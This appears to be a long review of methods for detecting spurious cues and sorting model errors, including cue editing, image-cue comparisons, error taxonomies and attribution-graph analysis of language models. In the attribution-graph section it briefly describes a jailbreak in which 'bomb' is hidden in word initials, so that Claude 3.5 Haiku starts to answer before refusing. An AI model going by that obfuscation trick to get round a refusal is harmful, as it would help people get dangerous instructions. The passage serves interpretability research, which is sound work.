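Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the cue in the last row, despite its high odds ratio. A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee reliance, but this cue is a poor example of that. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two of the confirmed cues, and the result missed significance because there were only 27 pairs. The researchers calculated that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 0.05 level, and their own level was stricter. About 120 pairs would have given an 80% chance at the 0.01 level. The cue is also nearly a special case of the one above it, which the edits confirmed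 for BERT. It would be odd for BERT to use opposite absolutes in general but not "always" and "never".

The same caution applies to some of RoBERTa's results, such as the one for opposite absolutes, where the p-value was 0.17 with 47 pairs. The fourth row is better evidence that the two models differ, because RoBERTa's average change there was close to zero with 78 pairs.

The nine confirmed cues also represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three are versions of word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words, and one is length. When several cues occur in the same text, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes.

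### What an edit can get wrong

In one edit that Ravuru and Srivastava publish, the original hypothesis used "neither" and "no one" to deny that any Hindu or Buddhist temple in Nepal could be a pagoda. GPT-4o replaced these words with "cannot" and "unknown". The code that checks for negation lists "not" and "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as removed. If BERT responds to negation in general, edits like this will understate how much it relies on negation.

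Other edits can overstate a cue's effect by accidentally changing the correct label. The researchers edited examples whose correct label was the one the cue suggests, so if a rewrite turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a perfect model will lower its probability for "contradiction". A human reviewer checked 50 of the language-inference edits and, on a strict reading, found that five had changed the label this way. At worst, errors at that rate could lower the average by ten points, which is more than the measured change for four of the nine confirmed cues. The reviewer considered all five borderline, so the distortion is probably much smaller.

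The examples also came from the training data, so a model may be more confident about the original wording simply because it has seen it before. A useful control would be to rewrite the same texts just as heavily but keep the cue.

A test on film reviews gives some evidence on whether rewriting alone lowers BERT's confidence. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on two sentiment datasets, and it proposed words such as "terrible" and "excellent" as cues. Five cues on one dataset and eight on the other appeared in enough reviews to be tested. The edits confirmed none of them, and the average change was under one point. Rewriting alone therefore didn't make BERT much less confident, at least on this task and in the single training run they tested.

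The researchers see this as the right result, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. However, BERT may still use "terrible". A review that is still negative after the edit must contain other signs of a negative opinion, and these may be enough for the same prediction. Removing any cue, including a shortcut, can have little effect when other evidence supports the same prediction.

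The edits can't show whether a cue is spurious, either. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" caused the largest change, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are reasonable evidence of toxicity, so a person still has to decide which of the confirmed cues a model shouldn't use.

### Does removing the shortcut remove the errors?

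UNMASK's edits test reliance mostly on examples where the cue points to the right answer, so they don't measure how many errors disappear, but retraining gives some evidence about that. Retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed cues raised its overall accuracy on HANS, a test set in which word overlap often misleads, from 52% to 65%. The share of false entailments with high overlap that it correctly rejected rose from 10% to 55%, although the 55% figure varied greatly between training runs. The overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer on these examples, so the improvement is fairly good evidence that the shortcut had been causing errors.

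For CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used the code for each cue to sort training comments into groups, then retrained BERT's last layer on groups of equal size. They measured accuracy on the worst of 16 test groups, each combining a label with one of eight demographic identities. The table compares ways of finding the cues.

| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 |
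| Words that correlate with the label | 64.8 |
| Proposals from a language model, without screening | 65.1 |
| Words that correlate with the label, after UNMASK's screening | 68.2 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 |

UNMASK raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 55.7% to 72.1% without demographic labels. This matched an earlier study, which reached 70.1% using groups that people had labelled by hand. UNMASK's cues covered all eight identities except "male" and "female".

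Most of the benefit seems to come from proposing and screening cues, not from the edits. BERT scored 70.7% with all ten screened cues and 71.8% without the one that failed a stricter edit test, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The retraining method mattered more. With another method, UNMASK's cues gave 66.0% and the simple word list gave 69.3%.

Retraining is weaker evidence when it also adds new data. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) starts from errors and describes them in words. It clusters texts by meaning and keeps the clusters with an above-average error rate. One language model describes what the texts in a cluster have in common, and another checks which texts fit the description. This continues until the description fits more than 80% of the texts in the cluster and less than 20% of those outside it, or until five attempts have failed.

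A language model then wrote 1,000 new training texts from the descriptions. On news articles, training on these texts raised a small classifier's accuracy from 75.8% to 83.4%, compared with 80.7% when the language model saw only examples from the clusters, with no description. On a question-sorting task, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 79.2% with descriptions and to 78.0% without. The descriptions helped, but most of the gain came from having more data of roughly the right kind.

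DISCERN's descriptions help people recognise similar texts. In a study, 24 participants judged whether new texts resembled a cluster. Those who read a description of the cluster were correct 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw examples from it. The descriptions are therefore useful as hypotheses, but neither the study nor the retraining tests whether the described property causes the errors.

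In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) similarly find combinations of words that distinguish wrong predictions from right ones. These patterns are more precise than a sentence, but they too are only associated with errors. Someone could turn either kind of result into code and test it with edits, as in UNMASK.

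### Comparing natural images with and without a cue

Editing photographs convincingly is harder than editing sentences, so some researchers compare images that already differ. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that accept images. For each object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks the images by how clearly each thing appears. The researchers ask the model whether it sees the object in the images at the top and bottom of each ranking.

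They run the comparison separately on images with and without the object:

recognition gap = P("yes" | object, cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P("yes" | no object, cue) − P("yes" | no object, no cue)

Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant that wasn't there seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

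SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap for each object, which makes the gaps look bigger than they are. To measure this effect, the team ranked images at random 16 times and kept the largest recognition gap. The table gives the results on COCO, averaged over objects, in per cent.

| Model | Recognition with cue | Recognition without cue | Gap from random rankings | Hallucination with cue | Hallucination without cue |
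|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 8.7 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | – | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 8.6 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 8.4 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

More than half of each recognition gap could therefore come from choosing the largest of many gaps. On HardImageNet, a smaller dataset of objects with strong spurious cues, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points, compared with 5.3 for random rankings.

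The hallucination results are more convincing. Picking the largest gap inflates them too, but another test used an existing set of photographs that contain a cue without the object. GPT-4o-mini reported the missing object in 3.2% of these photographs and in 0.3% of random ones. For Qwen2-VL, the rates were 9.5% and 1.1%. The models tested are small and most are now old, but Qwen3.5, from February 2026, still had clear gaps on COCO.

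Even a large gap shows only that errors are more common with or without the cue, because nobody has changed the cue itself. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden, and any of these could cause the error instead. Hosseini and colleagues also tested images from HardImageNet after removing the parts that contained the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50% of images with strong cues and 37% of those with weak ones. The rest of the image is therefore often enough for a "yes", but the test doesn't identify which part matters. The missing patches may also have revealed the object's rough outline.

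### Explaining a single mistake

The methods so far average over many inputs, whereas a counterfactual explanation alters a single input until the model changes its answer, as Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation does. Delzer and Bender give the example of a smile detector. If the algorithm changes the prediction by altering the mouth, the detector is probably using the right feature. If it makes a watermark more or less visible instead, the detector may be using a shortcut. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls these true and false counterfactuals. The change has to be meaningful, because faint noise can also alter a prediction without showing what the model relies on.

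Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, change the network's internal representation of the image instead of the pixels. They begin with a bank of 170 concepts, such as stripes, snow and blurriness. For each one, they train a linear classifier to separate the representations of images with and without the concept, which gives a direction cᵢ. For a misclassified image with representation z and correct label y, they then look for a small set of changes that corrects the answer:

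minimise ℓ(y, t(z + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

Here ℓ is the loss and t is the rest of the network. The last two terms keep the changes few and small. The method can't add a concept that is already present or remove one that is already absent. If a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, a high score for "stripes" means that adding stripes to the representation would help correct the mistake.

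Unlike a heatmap, this method can give a high score to something missing from the image. The researchers trained 20 networks to recognise animals, each with one planted correlation. For one network, all the training pictures of dogs contained snow. They then analysed misclassified pictures that lacked the cue. The planted cue was among the top three concepts 95% of the time, compared with 4% when they ran the same pictures through a network trained without the correlation. The score therefore depends on what the network learned, unlike many of the heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested. The comparison may slightly overstate the method's advantage, since the second network presumably got many of the pictures right and left little to correct.

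The medical examples are less conclusive. A network trained only on frontal chest X-rays misclassified 150 side views, and "lateral view" had the most negative score for every one. The training data make it plausible that the side view caused these errors. But the concept's scores on side views that the network classified correctly would be more informative, because the concept might matter just as much there.

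The method also depends on each direction representing the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this for 148 concepts in an ImageNet network. They trained ordinary concept classifiers, collected images that these wrongly flagged as containing the concept, and trained new classifiers on those images. Although none of these images contained the concept, the new classifiers still detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the originals. The two sets of directions were also similar (average cosine similarity 0.62).

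Abid and colleagues keep any concept whose classifier is at least 70% accurate, a standard that many of these concept-free classifiers would meet. A direction called "snow" might partly represent mountains, pale backgrounds or winter clothes. If the true cue isn't in the concept bank, the method tends to suggest something related. A high score for "snow" is therefore a good reason to add snow to the misclassified photographs and see whether the network then recognises the dogs.

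## Can language-model failures be sorted into useful categories?

If someone suspects that snow affects how an image classifier labels dogs, an auditor can test this by adding snow to a photograph of a dog. When a language model writes a wrong answer, it is often unclear what to suspect. Slice discovery methods mostly group an image classifier's mistakes by input, because each mistake is a single wrong label. A written answer can go wrong at any step, so two models may fail the same question for different reasons.

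Researchers cluster failures by grouping descriptions of what went wrong, which another language model usually writes. *ProbeLLM* (2026), for example, joins the text of each problem to an error description from GPT-5.2 and clusters the combined texts, so the groups depend on how the model failed as well as on the topic.

### How ErrorMap sorts errors

ErrorMap, by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, uses a language model (gpt-oss-120b) both to describe the errors and to group them:

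1. Describe each error. The analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and picks out the first major error. It then writes a summary and a short label.
2. Build the categories. The analyst model reads the labels in batches of up to 500, proposes categories and revises them as it sees more batches. It then assigns each label to one category. Repeating this inside each category gives up to three layers.

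In one example, a model had to find all positive whole-number solutions to a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 in all three orders but gave only one ordering as its final answer. The analyst model labelled this error "Incomplete solution set", which falls under the category Missing Required Element.

To build a general list of categories, ErrorAtlas, the team ran ErrorMap on 83 models and 35 datasets. The datasets cover exam questions, medicine, tables, code and the use of software tools. About 7,000 failures, or roughly 10% of the total, produced 17 categories. These are the six most common:

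| Category | What goes wrong | Prevalence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Required Element | The answer omits something the task asked for | 15.6 |
| Specification Misinterpretation | The model misunderstands the task | 11.5 |
| Logical Reasoning Error | An inference is invalid | 9.1 |
| Incorrect Identification | The answer mislabels an object or concept | 9.0 |
| Computation Error | A calculation or derivation is wrong | 8.5 |
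| Output Formatting Error | The answer breaks a formatting rule | 7.7 |

The team argues that researchers have neglected Missing Required Element, given how common it is. But whether it is the most common error depends on the choice of benchmarks. On three hard exam-style benchmarks, it accounted for 8% of errors and logical reasoning errors for 35%. Those benchmarks alone produced 947 logical reasoning errors, which is more than 9.1% of 7,000, so the percentages in the table are probably averages over datasets rather than shares of all errors. The models include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the frequencies may also be out of date.

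### Would another judge give the same label?

The main check on ErrorMap used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91% of the error descriptions and chose the assigned category over a random one 92% of the time. The category test is easy, because a random category will often be obviously wrong. The description test depends on Qwen detecting mistakes in a fluent explanation. One published description wrongly states that an answer about Soviet foreign policy never mentions the Warsaw Pact, when the answer considers and rejects it.

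In a more revealing test, the researchers reworded the instructions and compared by hand 100 pairs of labels for the same failures. In 75 pairs, the labels differed only in scope or detail, but in 25 they named different errors. The overall list of categories was more stable. A second run with reworded instructions and a larger sample recovered 88% of the categories, although a run with a smaller model and half the original sample recovered only 52%.

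Some failures fit more than one category. When GPT-4o was asked what the drug Tasmar contains, it named the active ingredient and explained what the drug treats, but left out the other ingredients. The team counts this as a missing element, but it could equally be a misunderstanding of the question.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured how much such overlaps matter. It focused on Compositional Collapse, a category in which a model mentions a necessary detail of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 looked for evidence of each type of failure. Half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one type. A program then gave each failure the first category that matched, and Collapse accounted for between 26% and 76% of failures depending on the order in which the program tested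 the categories. ErrorMap's rule of choosing the first major error is less arbitrary, but it also gives only one label to failures that may deserve several.

Beesetty also compared Claude's verdicts with those of native speakers, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

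| Judges | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and native speakers | Is the answer correct? | 0.93 |
| Claude and native speakers | Is the failure a Collapse? | 0.09 |
| Two native speakers of each language | Is the failure a Collapse? | 0.66 |
| Claude with the speakers' instructions, and the second speakers | Is the failure a Collapse? | 0.64 |

People could apply the category fairly consistently, although the 0.66 excludes 21 answers that the second speakers found unclear. Claude's original instructions defined the category more broadly. When Claude was given the speakers' definition, example and yes-or-no question, it agreed with the second speakers almost as closely as the first speakers had. The low agreement therefore came mostly from the instructions rather than the choice of judging model.

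Some of the supposed failures came from faulty questions. For one pair of problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations lacked a necessary clause, so a correct solution to the translated problem could not match the reference answer. In that part of the test, Claude reported Collapse 4.2 times as often as the native speakers did, compared with 1.2 times elsewhere. A model that has to explain why an answer is wrong may find a fault in the reasoning even when the error is in the question.

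### Clustering 30,000 descriptions

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) used a clustering algorithm to form groups and examined individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. In their tasks, a model must reason only from the documents it receives. They call a step unfaithful if the documents neither state nor imply it. They took all the wrong answers and a random 2,000 right ones from each of ten models. They then had Qwen3.5-27B write a free-form critique of each step, without a list of categories, and it flagged over 30,000 steps as unfaithful.

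The researchers turned each description into an embedding and reduced it to ten numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together. They then grouped the descriptions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters from dense regions and leaves out isolated points. This produced 138 clusters and left 14% of the descriptions unassigned. A language model named the clusters, and the researchers merged them by hand into eight categories.

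Many of the clusters reflected subject matter as much as the type of mistake:

| Cluster | Descriptions | Final category |
|---|---|---|
| Genealogical Relationship Confusion | 338 | Confusion |
| Geographic and Entity Conflation | 295 | Confusion |
| Fabricated Ranking from Lists | 282 | Groundedness Violation |
| Hallucinated Administrative Capital | 221 | Groundedness Violation |
| False Negatives on Explicit Data | 192 | Evidence Neglect |

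The algorithm put mixing up relatives and mixing up places in separate groups, and a person had to decide that they were the same kind of mistake. It grouped errors of logic too broadly, putting about 10,700 of them, some 40% of everything it clustered, into one group because the critiques used such similar, general language. The researchers had to collect more specific descriptions and cluster those separately. This gave four categories, including Overreaching Claim, as when a model reads that "almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas and concludes that every advance does.

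To check whether the categories depended on Qwen, the team repeated the process with Gemma-4-31B as the critic and arrived at the same eight. This is encouraging, but the team merged clusters into categories by hand, which leaves room for judgement. For example, they put a cluster called "Direct Contextual Contradiction" under Wrong Argument Reading, although the taxonomy has a separate Contradiction category. The frequencies were less stable. In a related test, Reversed Reasoning made up 26% of the logical errors in Qwen's critiques and 13% in Gemma's.

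Trained annotators applied the final categories well, with a kappa of 0.75, even though the researchers had chosen answers on which model judges disagreed. Models were worse at categorising errors than at detecting them. The best, Gemini-3.1-Pro, had an F1 score of 81% for detecting unfaithful steps and 72% for choosing the category.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) records 18 results for each task, showing which models passed and which failed, and groups tasks with similar results. The wording of a task has only a small influence on the grouping. The method produced 25 groups from 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. A language model then named the groups.

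Saban tested whether the groups predict failures by leaving out one model at a time, rebuilding the groups from the other 17, and predicting which groups the missing model would mostly fail. Predictions based on the most similar remaining model had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. The groups also helped with choosing test questions. When 50 questions were spread across the groups, the estimated ranking of a model's weaknesses had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 when they were spread across benchmarks and 0.34 when they were chosen at random. With 100 questions, spreading them across benchmarks worked as well as spreading them across the groups.

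These results are hard to trust because the failure rates look wrong. MBPP and HumanEval are both sets of short Python exercises, yet the published counts imply that all four leading models failed 453 of 500 tasks on MBPP and only 4 of 164 on HumanEval. On a group of business governance questions, Claude Sonnet failed every task, while the much older Llama-3 70B failed 7%. A fault in the prompts or scoring is a more likely explanation than a real weakness in the models.

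Three quarters of the tasks come from MBPP and from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with similarly odd results. Some groups combine MMLU knowledge questions with MBPP programming tasks, which Saban attributes to a shared pattern of failure across models. A shared scoring fault would produce the same pattern, and would also make it easy to predict one model's results from another's among the six that Saban tested directly. In a smaller experiment on conversations, Saban does attribute one group, which only GPT-5.4 failed, to the test set-up.

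Grouping failures by behaviour also doesn't solve the problem of naming the groups. When GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it each assigned a failure type to 15 groups, they agreed little (kappa 0.25). All their disagreements were about whether the failing models lacked knowledge or had reasoned badly. Only 55% of sampled tasks fitted the name of their group.

### Error patterns written as code

A category can be more precise if someone writes it as a program. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, do this for tasks where software can check the output. Their method, PALLA, works as follows:

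1. Collect outputs from a model. A checker, such as a compiler, separates the valid ones from the invalid ones and sorts the invalid ones by error message where it can.
2. For each group, GPT-5.4-mini writes short Python functions, called filters, that recognise the error from the beginning of an output.
3. Keep a filter if it catches invalid outputs and almost never rejects the model's valid ones.
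4. When the model writes something new, stop as soon as a filter recognises an error, and try again.

PALLA learned 20 filters for the errors Qwen2.5-7B made when writing in MLIR, a compiler language, and three of them caught 51.7% of those errors. One filter, which looks for three operators that don't exist, caught 35% by itself. The table shows the percentage of errors caught by all the filters, then by the top three.

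| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR code | 74.2 / 51.7 | 49.2 / 22.0 | 64.2 / 27.3 |
| Molecules | 58.1 / 35.5 | 59.6 / 48.2 | 74.3 / 62.4 |
| Summaries without private data | 92.7 / 48.8 | 90.8 / 32.3 | 55.6 / 33.3 |
| TypeScript code | 71.3 / 16.5 | 94.1 / 57.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |

Across all 20 combinations of task and model in the study, the top three filters caught a median of 37% of errors. The filters failed on Gemma's TypeScript code because 95% of it was already valid, which left few errors to learn from.

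The filters also worked on new problems, raising the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's TypeScript programs that compiled from 16% to 70%. The number of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 16 to 29 out of 50, so it wasn't just writing trivial programs that compile. Using the filters required generating about ten times as much text. Blocking one error can expose another. After the first round of filters, the most common syntax error fell from 260 to 7 per 500 programs, while a different error rose from 23 to 51. Kim and colleagues therefore learn filters in three rounds, but for Llama3.1-8B on TypeScript, a later round only replaced some errors with others.

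A filter can predict errors without describing their cause. One filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any TypeScript output that starts with blank space, because when that model starts this way, the program is almost always empty. The same filter would reject good code from Gemma, which often starts valid programs with a blank line. In MLIR, filters caught 69% of errors from the model they were derived from but only 24% of errors from other models.

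### Topics, missing skills and causes

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes between individual errors, the categories researchers assign to them, the hidden failure modes those categories approximate, and the interventions that might help. A category's name can make it seem closer to a cause than it is. "Hallucinated Administrative Capital" is largely a topic. "Computation Error" sounds like a missing skill, but ErrorMap's instructions tell the analyst model to name the missing skill behind each failure, so the method assumes there is one. Researchers could test the category by giving the models a calculator and checking whether computation errors disappear while other errors remain. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention that tools can fix calculation mistakes, but don't run this test.

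Topics can still be useful as warnings. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, grouped 4,900 school mathematics problems by curriculum topic. GPT-3.5 had five topics with at least one wrong answer for every two right ones, and these contained 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one such topic, which contained 11% of its errors. Automatic methods had mixed success at rediscovering such topics, but people got better at anticipating a model's mistakes after being taught its known weak topics.

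Evidence that a taxonomy has led to a repair is limited. PALLA's filters are the clearest case, but they block errors without changing the model. Pham and colleagues trained small models with a reward for faithful steps as well as correct answers. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 63.5 on multi-document questions, compared with 60.2 when only answers were rewarded, and its faithfulness also improved. However, the reward only counted steps as faithful or unfaithful, so the eight categories contributed at most indirectly. They may have helped with detection, since Gemma-4-31B's F1 score for spotting unfaithful steps was 78% when its instructions listed them and 69% when they did not.

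None of these studies clearly exposes a shortcut based on a spurious cue. An analyst model that is given one wrong answer and a correct solution can describe where they differ, but it isn't shown how the tested model would have answered without the cue. *ProbeLLM* comes closer by comparing failures with similar problems that the tested model got right.

The closest thing to a shortcut appears among the correct answers in GRACE. Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The documents didn't give the team's location, so the model relied on its own knowledge that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, and reached the expected answer. Adding a sentence that places the team in another city could test whether the model ignores its documents. About half of the GRACE test answers with at least one unfaithful step were correct, although this sample over-represents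 difficult cases.

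## What differs inside a language model when it fails?

A language model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, and another model's description of the mistake is even less direct. Some researchers therefore compare a model's internal computation when it is right and when it is wrong, or look for the internal features that push it towards a harmful reply.

### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

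A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model's layers update these lists one after another. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Individual neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

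A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses these numbers as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. One common version computes

f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where x is the model's list of numbers, f is the list of features, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few features are active at once, many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a place or a tone of voice. Each feature i also has a direction dᵢ, the column of W_dec that it adds to the reconstruction.

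A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place. If transcoders replace all the MLPs and the attention patterns stay fixed at their values for one prompt, each active feature affects later features linearly, so software can calculate how much it contributed to each of them and to the next token. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. "Error nodes" account for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. A full graph is too large to read, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

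The graph describes the version of the model with transcoders in it, so its predictions need testing. Researchers steer with feature i by adding a multiple of its direction dᵢ to the model's internal values a, giving a + αdᵢ, and then watch what the model writes. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. They can also clamp a feature by holding its activation at a chosen value, such as zero.

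### How one kind of hallucination happens

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these tools to trace a made-up answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model says it has no record of such a person. The attribution graph contains a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever the assistant is asked a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer suppress the group, and the model replies "basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport apparently at random.

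The hallucination occurs when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For a less well-known researcher, the features were inactive and the model responded that it didn't know, without any intervention.

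A familiar name usually means that the model can answer, and the model partly relies on the name, much like a shortcut, instead of on whether it has the particular fact. The counter-evidence group would be questions on obscure facts about well-known people. The team didn't measure the error rate on such questions, so the example shows how this mistake can happen but not how many hallucinations it explains.

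The account is also incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from those successes.

Another limitation of attribution graphs is that they contain only active features, so they can't show that a mistake happened because some feature stayed inactive. A heatmap of an X-ray similarly can't highlight a missing chest tube. In one case, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to answer before it refused. The graph for this response didn't explain the delay, so the researchers compared it with the graph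 for the plain request, which the model had refused at once. In that graph, features for "making a bomb" led to features for harmful requests. In the disguised version, the "making a bomb" features were still inactive when the model had just spelled out the word. Activating one of them at that point could make the model refuse immediately.

### Judging a reasoning step from its graph

Explaining one graph by hand takes a long time. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to learn from thousands of them whether right and wrong steps look different. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, has four steps:

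1. Replace the MLPs of a language model, here Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with transcoders. Each has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token.
2. Let the model solve a problem in writing, and build an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step.
3. Summarise each graph as a list of numbers. These include the number of active features, the model's confidence, the strength and influence of the features, how they are spread across layers, and how densely the graph is connected.
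4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is right or wrong.

The team tested the method on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions, and the school-mathematics questions in GSM8K. For the first two, they kept a label only if a program and a larger language model agreed, but for GSM8K they relied on the larger model alone. They compared the method with ten others based on the model's confidence or raw internal values. The table gives the results in per cent. Average precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of all steps that are wrong.

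| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best baseline | Average precision, graphs | Average precision, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.2 | 75.9 | 58.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2 | 92.5 | 76.5 | 28.9 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 6.6 | 70.2 | 62.6 | 14.3 | 10.8 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, and the arithmetic result is strong. But errors are so rare that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the method also flags 37% of the right ones. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors and flag about 3,700 correct steps, so 97% of its warnings would be false. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker, partly because building the graphs takes so much computation.

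The comparison may somewhat overstate the method's advantage. Two of the baselines were classifiers trained on the model's raw internal values, averaged over the step, and both scored only about 54% on arithmetic. On the other two tasks, they did best with values from before the first layer, which suggests they had learned little. Better-designed classifiers might close some of the gap.

The shape of the graph also contributes less than the method's name implies. Leaving out all the measures of shape, such as density and path length, lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the strength and influence of the features lowered it to 88.3%.

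### No common signature of error

If wrong reasoning had a general internal signature, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. The next table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for each combination of training and test task.

| Trained on | Tested on true or false | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
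| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to true-or-false expressions, beats the best baseline for the task. Two score below 50%, so the signs of error learned from one task, if anything, indicated correctness in the other. Training on all three tasks together works about as well as training on arithmetic or GSM8K alone, so one classifier can learn several patterns. But it still needs labelled errors from each kind of task, which limits its use for finding failures nobody has seen before.

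### Repairing a calculation

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the differences they found could help correct a mistake. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98 and added 7 to get 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, partly because of an unusually high activation in a late layer. They traced this activation to a single feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplication.

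They reran the model up to the point of failure and clamped this feature to zero. The model now added 7 to 14 to get 21, multiplied by 7, and gave the correct answer, 147.

In a second example, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model reached 41 correctly but then misread the minus sign and answered −42. This time the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model answered −41. The feature was weak during this error but strong during the earlier one, so its right level depends on what the next step requires.

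These repairs show that the features can change the model's answer in these two problems. They are weaker evidence that the method found why the model went wrong. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next word, so clamping a multiplication feature may do little more than stop the model from writing "Multiply". In the first example, addition is the only operation left once multiplication is unavailable, so forbidding the word might have had the same effect.

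Two successes also don't establish a success rate. A fuller test would apply the same procedure to every flagged step and count how many it corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong. It would also compare these results with those from clamping other active features.

### When a model misuses retrieved documents

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a model that answers questions using documents from a search system. Such models often give wrong answers even when the documents contain the right one. The researchers built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

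On all three sets, the graphs for right answers had longer chains of influence and more connections. Influence was spread more evenly in these graphs, while in those for wrong answers it was concentrated more in a few central tokens. Right answers involved more activity in the middle layers, and wrong ones more in the early layers. The team found the same general pattern in another model, Qwen3 8B. A classifier trained on the graphs judged whether answers were correct more accurately than the model did when asked about its own answers, by 11.5 percentage points on average, but the team didn't compare it with any other method.

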